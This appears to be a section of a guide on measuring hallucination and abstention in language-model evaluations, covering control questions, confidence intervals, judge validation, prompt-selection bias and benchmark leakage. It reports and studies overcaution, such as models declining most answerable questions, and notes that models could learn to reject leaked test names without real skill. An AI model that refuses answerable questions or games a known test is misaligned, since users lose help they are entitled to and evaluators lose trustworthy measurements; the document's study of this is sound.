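Checks can also miss faulty questions. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) filtered a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Their first filter removed 6,113 questions that depended on a missing picture. They had checked whether it deleted good questions, but not how many bad ones it let through, and a later review found another 2,180. Researchers should therefore read samples of both the prompts that pass each filter and those that fail.

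### Why controls change the result

Suppose you ask two models 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions each. Model A declines 90 of the unanswerable questions and model B declines 75, so A does better on those. But A also declines 40 of the answerable questions, while B declines three.

The difference matters more in ordinary use, where most questions have answers. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 real questions are unanswerable and that both models behave as they did in the test.

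| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined in the test | 90% | 75% |
| Answerable questions declined in the test | 40% | 3% |
| Fabricated answers to the 20 unanswerable questions | 2 | 5 |
| Answerable questions wrongly declined, out of 980 | 392 | about 29 |

Model A avoids three fabrications but wrongly declines about 363 more questions, or roughly 120 for each fabrication avoided. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but probably not for film trivia. If both errors mattered equally, A would be the better choice only when more than 71% of questions were unanswerable.

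Bang and colleagues measured both errors in several models. Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of short questions about real subjects and accepted only 13% of invented things as real, while Mistral Nemo declined 1% and accepted 83%. Neither model is clearly better, because each avoids one error by making the other. Llama-3.1-405B did better than the smaller Llama on both measures, declining 57% and accepting 7%, so general caution can't explain its advantage.

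A model may be right to decline an answerable question if it would otherwise answer wrongly. To measure excessive refusal, a researcher therefore needs control questions that the model answered correctly when asked beforehand in neutral wording. The model may still answer a control wrongly during the test, so the results should show correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. In *Refusing the Impossible*, models that fabricated more on impossible requests also tended to fabricate more on solvable ones (correlation 0.64), so part of a model's fabrication rate reflects a general tendency to fabricate rather than the effect of the trigger.

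### Wording, repetition and chance

A result from a single wording may depend on that wording. Bang and colleagues used ten wordings for their questions about invented things. In the test of impossible meetings, each wording should appear with both impossible and real pairs, so that the two kinds of pairs don't also differ in wording.

The instructions given with a question can also affect a model's score. Huang and colleagues found that a single placeholder character in the system prompt made the difference between a score of 58.2% and one of 83.9% for one model, enough to move it from last place to first. The model had copied the style of the example answer. The same prompt lowered another model's score by only 17 questions out of 60,389. This was a multiple-choice test, where scoring software may not count an answer in the wrong format, but the result shows that the same instruction can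 affect models very differently.

Sampling adds another source of variation, so the researcher should ask each question several times, each time in a new conversation and with the settings users normally have. *Refusing the Impossible* used one response per prompt, nearly always at temperature zero, so it can't show how often a model would respond differently to the same request.

Even then, 100 prompts are only a sample of all the prompts the researcher could have written. Model B abstained on 75 of the 100, so the 95% confidence interval for its true abstention rate is about 66% to 82%. If researchers repeated the test many times with new prompts of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

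These figures come from the Wilson method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends it over the more common formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the common formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets a perfect score, that formula wrongly gives an uncertainty of zero. By the Wilson method, a model that fabricates on none of 20 prompts could still have a true fabrication rate as high as 16%.

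Repeating the same prompts doesn't make up for having too few. Suppose a model always fabricates on 25 of 100 prompts and never on the other 75. Running each prompt ten times produces 250 fabrications in 1,000 responses. Treating those responses as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 28%, which is much too narrow. The 900 repeats add no information about how the model would respond to new prompts, so the correct interval is still about 18% to 34%.

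Real models are less extreme, but their outcomes still depend heavily on the prompt. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model only 15%. The researchers therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts. Questions about the same person or event need similar treatment, since a model that correctly answers one question about Watt's life will probably do well on the others. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters is also unreliable in small tests, and they recommend Bayesian methods instead.

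### Deciding what counts as an abstention

The researcher should write the marking rule before collecting responses, because a choice made afterwards could favour the expected result. Clear cases need little discussion, so the rule should concentrate on doubtful ones. These are possible replies to the question of when Watt and Nietzsche first met:

| Reply | Label |
|---|---|
| "They never met. Watt died before Nietzsche was born." | Abstention that corrects the premise |
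| "I don't know when they met." | Abstention that leaves the premise standing |
| "I'm not sure, but perhaps in the 1860s." | Hedged guess |
| "They met in Basel in 1869." | Confident fabrication |
| "They never met, but Watt knew Nietzsche's father." | Abstention with a new fabrication |
| No text | No answer |

A marker who can choose only between "abstained" and "fabricated" would treat the first, second and fifth replies as equally good. But the second could leave a reader believing in the meeting, and the fifth is false, because Nietzsche's father was born only six years before Watt died. Jung and Gonen found false additions like this.

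*Cancer-Myth* uses a three-level scale to account for partial corrections. A response scores 1 if it accurately corrects the false presupposition, 0 if it hints at the problem but doesn't explain it clearly or fully, and −1 if it misses the problem. Suppose two models each have a full-correction rate of 30% on 100 questions. If the first partly corrects another 60 and misses 10, while the second misses the remaining 70, their average scores are 0.2 and −0.4.

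The average can mislead too. A model that partly corrects every question gets the same score, zero, as one that fully corrects half and misses the rest. Publishing the number of responses at each level avoids both problems, but finer scales are harder to apply. *Cancer-Myth* also reports the rate of full corrections, partly because partial corrections are hard to tell from none.

### Checking the judge against people

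Large tests usually rely on a model judge, and researchers should compare its labels with human ones. For *Refusing the Impossible*, one of the researchers labelled 138 responses by hand, and the judge gave the same label to 130 of them.

| Human label | Judge: hallucination | Judge: refusal | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 47 |

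The agreement rate was 94%, with a 95% interval of about 89% to 97%. If the person and the judge had assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would have agreed about a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.91. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so the totals were similar: the judge found 47 hallucinations and the person found 45.

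This is a strong result, but the 94% agreement rate may be somewhat too high. The person first labelled the responses without seeing the judge's labels, then rechecked every disagreement. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it. A fairer check would use two people who label everything independently and settle their differences before they see the judge's labels.

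The overall agreement rate can also hide a useless judge. If a model abstains on 90% of prompts, a judge that labels every response an abstention will agree with people 90% of the time without detecting a single fabrication. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with the three judges that checked their questions. Two of them approved between 92% and 99% of the questions, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the third. Including known errors in the sample shows whether a judge can detect them.

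Even a fairly good judge can distort a comparison between models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct responses but also 30% of incorrect ones. If the correct response is to abstain, a model that abstains half the time will score 60% (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%), and one that abstains 90% of the time will score 84%. The measured gap is then 24 percentage points, although the real gap is 40.

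If a researcher knows both error rates, a simple formula recovers the true figure:

true rate = (reported rate − share of incorrect responses accepted) / (share of correct responses accepted − share of incorrect responses accepted)

For the first model this is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. In practice the judge's error rates are estimated from a limited number of human labels, which adds uncertainty. With 100 responses labelled correct and 100 labelled incorrect, Lee and colleagues' formulas give the corrected 50% a margin of error of about nine points either way, even if the judge marks a very large number of responses.

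The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the test as in the labelled sample. That may not hold if one model writes short rejections and another puts its corrections in the middle of long answers. The labelled sample should therefore include enough responses from each model, to both impossible and real prompts, to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model.

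Empty responses need their own scoring rule. In *Refusing the Impossible*, some reasoning models used up their token limit before answering. The judge was also given a note explaining that the task was impossible, and it often labelled these empty responses refusals, apparently because the note supplied the reason the model had not given. The researchers therefore bypassed the judge and labelled the responses "degenerate output", which they count as a form of hallucination. The rule affected 33 of 6,137 responses.

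It makes sense not to count an empty response as a refusal, but an empty response doesn't contain an invented fact either. Counting empty responses as hallucinations raised the rate for MiniMax-M3, the best model in the study, by about five percentage points. When the researchers gave another MiniMax model a second try at nine of its unanswered prompts, six of the responses were refusals. "No answer" should be a separate category, so that readers can see how often the model failed to reply and how often it made something up.

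### Prompts chosen because they fooled a model

Test designers often discard the prompts that models handle well. *ActuBench* (2026), a test of insurance mathematics, keeps the 100 questions out of 200 on which the tested models did worst, and calls this a standard method. Discarding easy questions helps distinguish between strong models, but the resulting error rate no longer applies to the original set.

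When a researcher builds a test from prompts on which a model fabricated, part of the test's apparent difficulty is luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of fabricating on each of 200 prompts, and the researcher keeps the 100 or so on which it does. The model fabricated on all of these the first time, but it will fabricate on only about half of them when asked again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

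The effect can be small. *Phantom Gains* (2026) selected problems that a model had solved between 25% and 75% of the time in eight tries. The average success rate was 52.2% in those tries and 55.2% in 128 new ones. The paper rightly used only the new tries as its baseline.

Keeping only the questions that a model fails can also make a test unfair to that model. The questions in *Cancer-Myth* came from three runs, aimed at GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers kept those that the target failed. Before the doctors' review, 868 of the 1,692 questions came from the run aimed at GPT-4o. GPT-4o later fully corrected only 5.8% of the final set, compared with 15.4% for the older GPT-4 Turbo, which was not a target. Gemini had the highest rate, 27.2%, even though it was also a target. It did much better on the questions aimed at GPT-4o than on those aimed at itself, so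 the ranking depends partly on how many questions came from each run.

Huang and colleagues tested for this kind of bias in a set of questions about everyday life in Taiwan. From 2,665 questions, they had kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. They then repeated the selection with only six of the models and tested the seventh on the questions selected. Its score fell by 8 to 16 percentage points compared with the full set, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. At least in this case, selection made the test harder without favouring particular models. The seven models had scored between 47% and 75%, but within six weeks a newer model scored 91.6%.

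A simpler precaution is to use models outside the final comparison to choose the prompts. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), a paper on social bias, does this with slightly smaller models. The prompts will still be harder than average, but no tested model will be at a special disadvantage.

### From artificial prompts to real use

A high fabrication rate on difficult prompts doesn't show how often users meet fabrications, and neither does a high rating on real questions. *Cancer-Myth* reports that three cancer doctors gave GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 25 real patient questions an average of 4.13 out of 5, but the model fully corrected only 15.4% of the false presuppositions in the paper's artificial questions. These results are compatible because the doctors rated each answer as a whole, and they noticed that models often left real patients' misconceptions uncorrected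 too.

To estimate how many fabrications a trigger causes in real use, people need to count how often it occurs in a random sample of real conversations. If impossible premises appear in 2% of prompts and raise the fabrication rate on those prompts by 35 percentage points, they cause about seven extra fabrications per 1,000 prompts. This estimate assumes that the premises in the test are as hard to detect as the ones users write. Users' premises may be easier to detect, since researchers tend to make theirs plausible deliberately.

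### Leaked questions and search tools

Once a test is public, its questions may enter the training data of later models. *Refusing the Impossible* argues that impossible requests avoid this problem because no correct solution can appear in the training text. That is true of the code, but the published notes identify the invented packages, so a model could learn to reject those names without getting better at recognising other invented ones.

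Bang and colleagues therefore generate new questions for each run of their test. On their short questions about real subjects, a model's scores still typically varied by only about one percentage point across three runs. Jung and Gonen's software can also generate new names. If a model rejects the published names much more often than new ones made in the same way, leakage is a likely explanation.

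Comparing leaked questions with other questions is less reliable. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy questions tend to be shorter and more formulaic, and so are probably more likely to recur online. A model could then do better on leaked questions without having memorised them. The paper proposes comparing only questions of similar difficulty, as measured by models that are older than the test or whose training data are known not to contain it.

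A model with web search can find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination: search results that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, pages that contain background to the question, and pages that contain the answer. If a question is about an invented package, the only search result might be the benchmark it was invented for.

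A model with search may find the list of trick questions online. Turning search off prevents this, but it also removes a tool that many users have, so researchers should run the test both ways. They should record the date, since somebody may later publish a package under one of the invented names. They should also read the search logs to check whether a model declined because its search found nothing, which is proper use of the tool, or because it found the list, which doesn't show that it can recognise an invented name.
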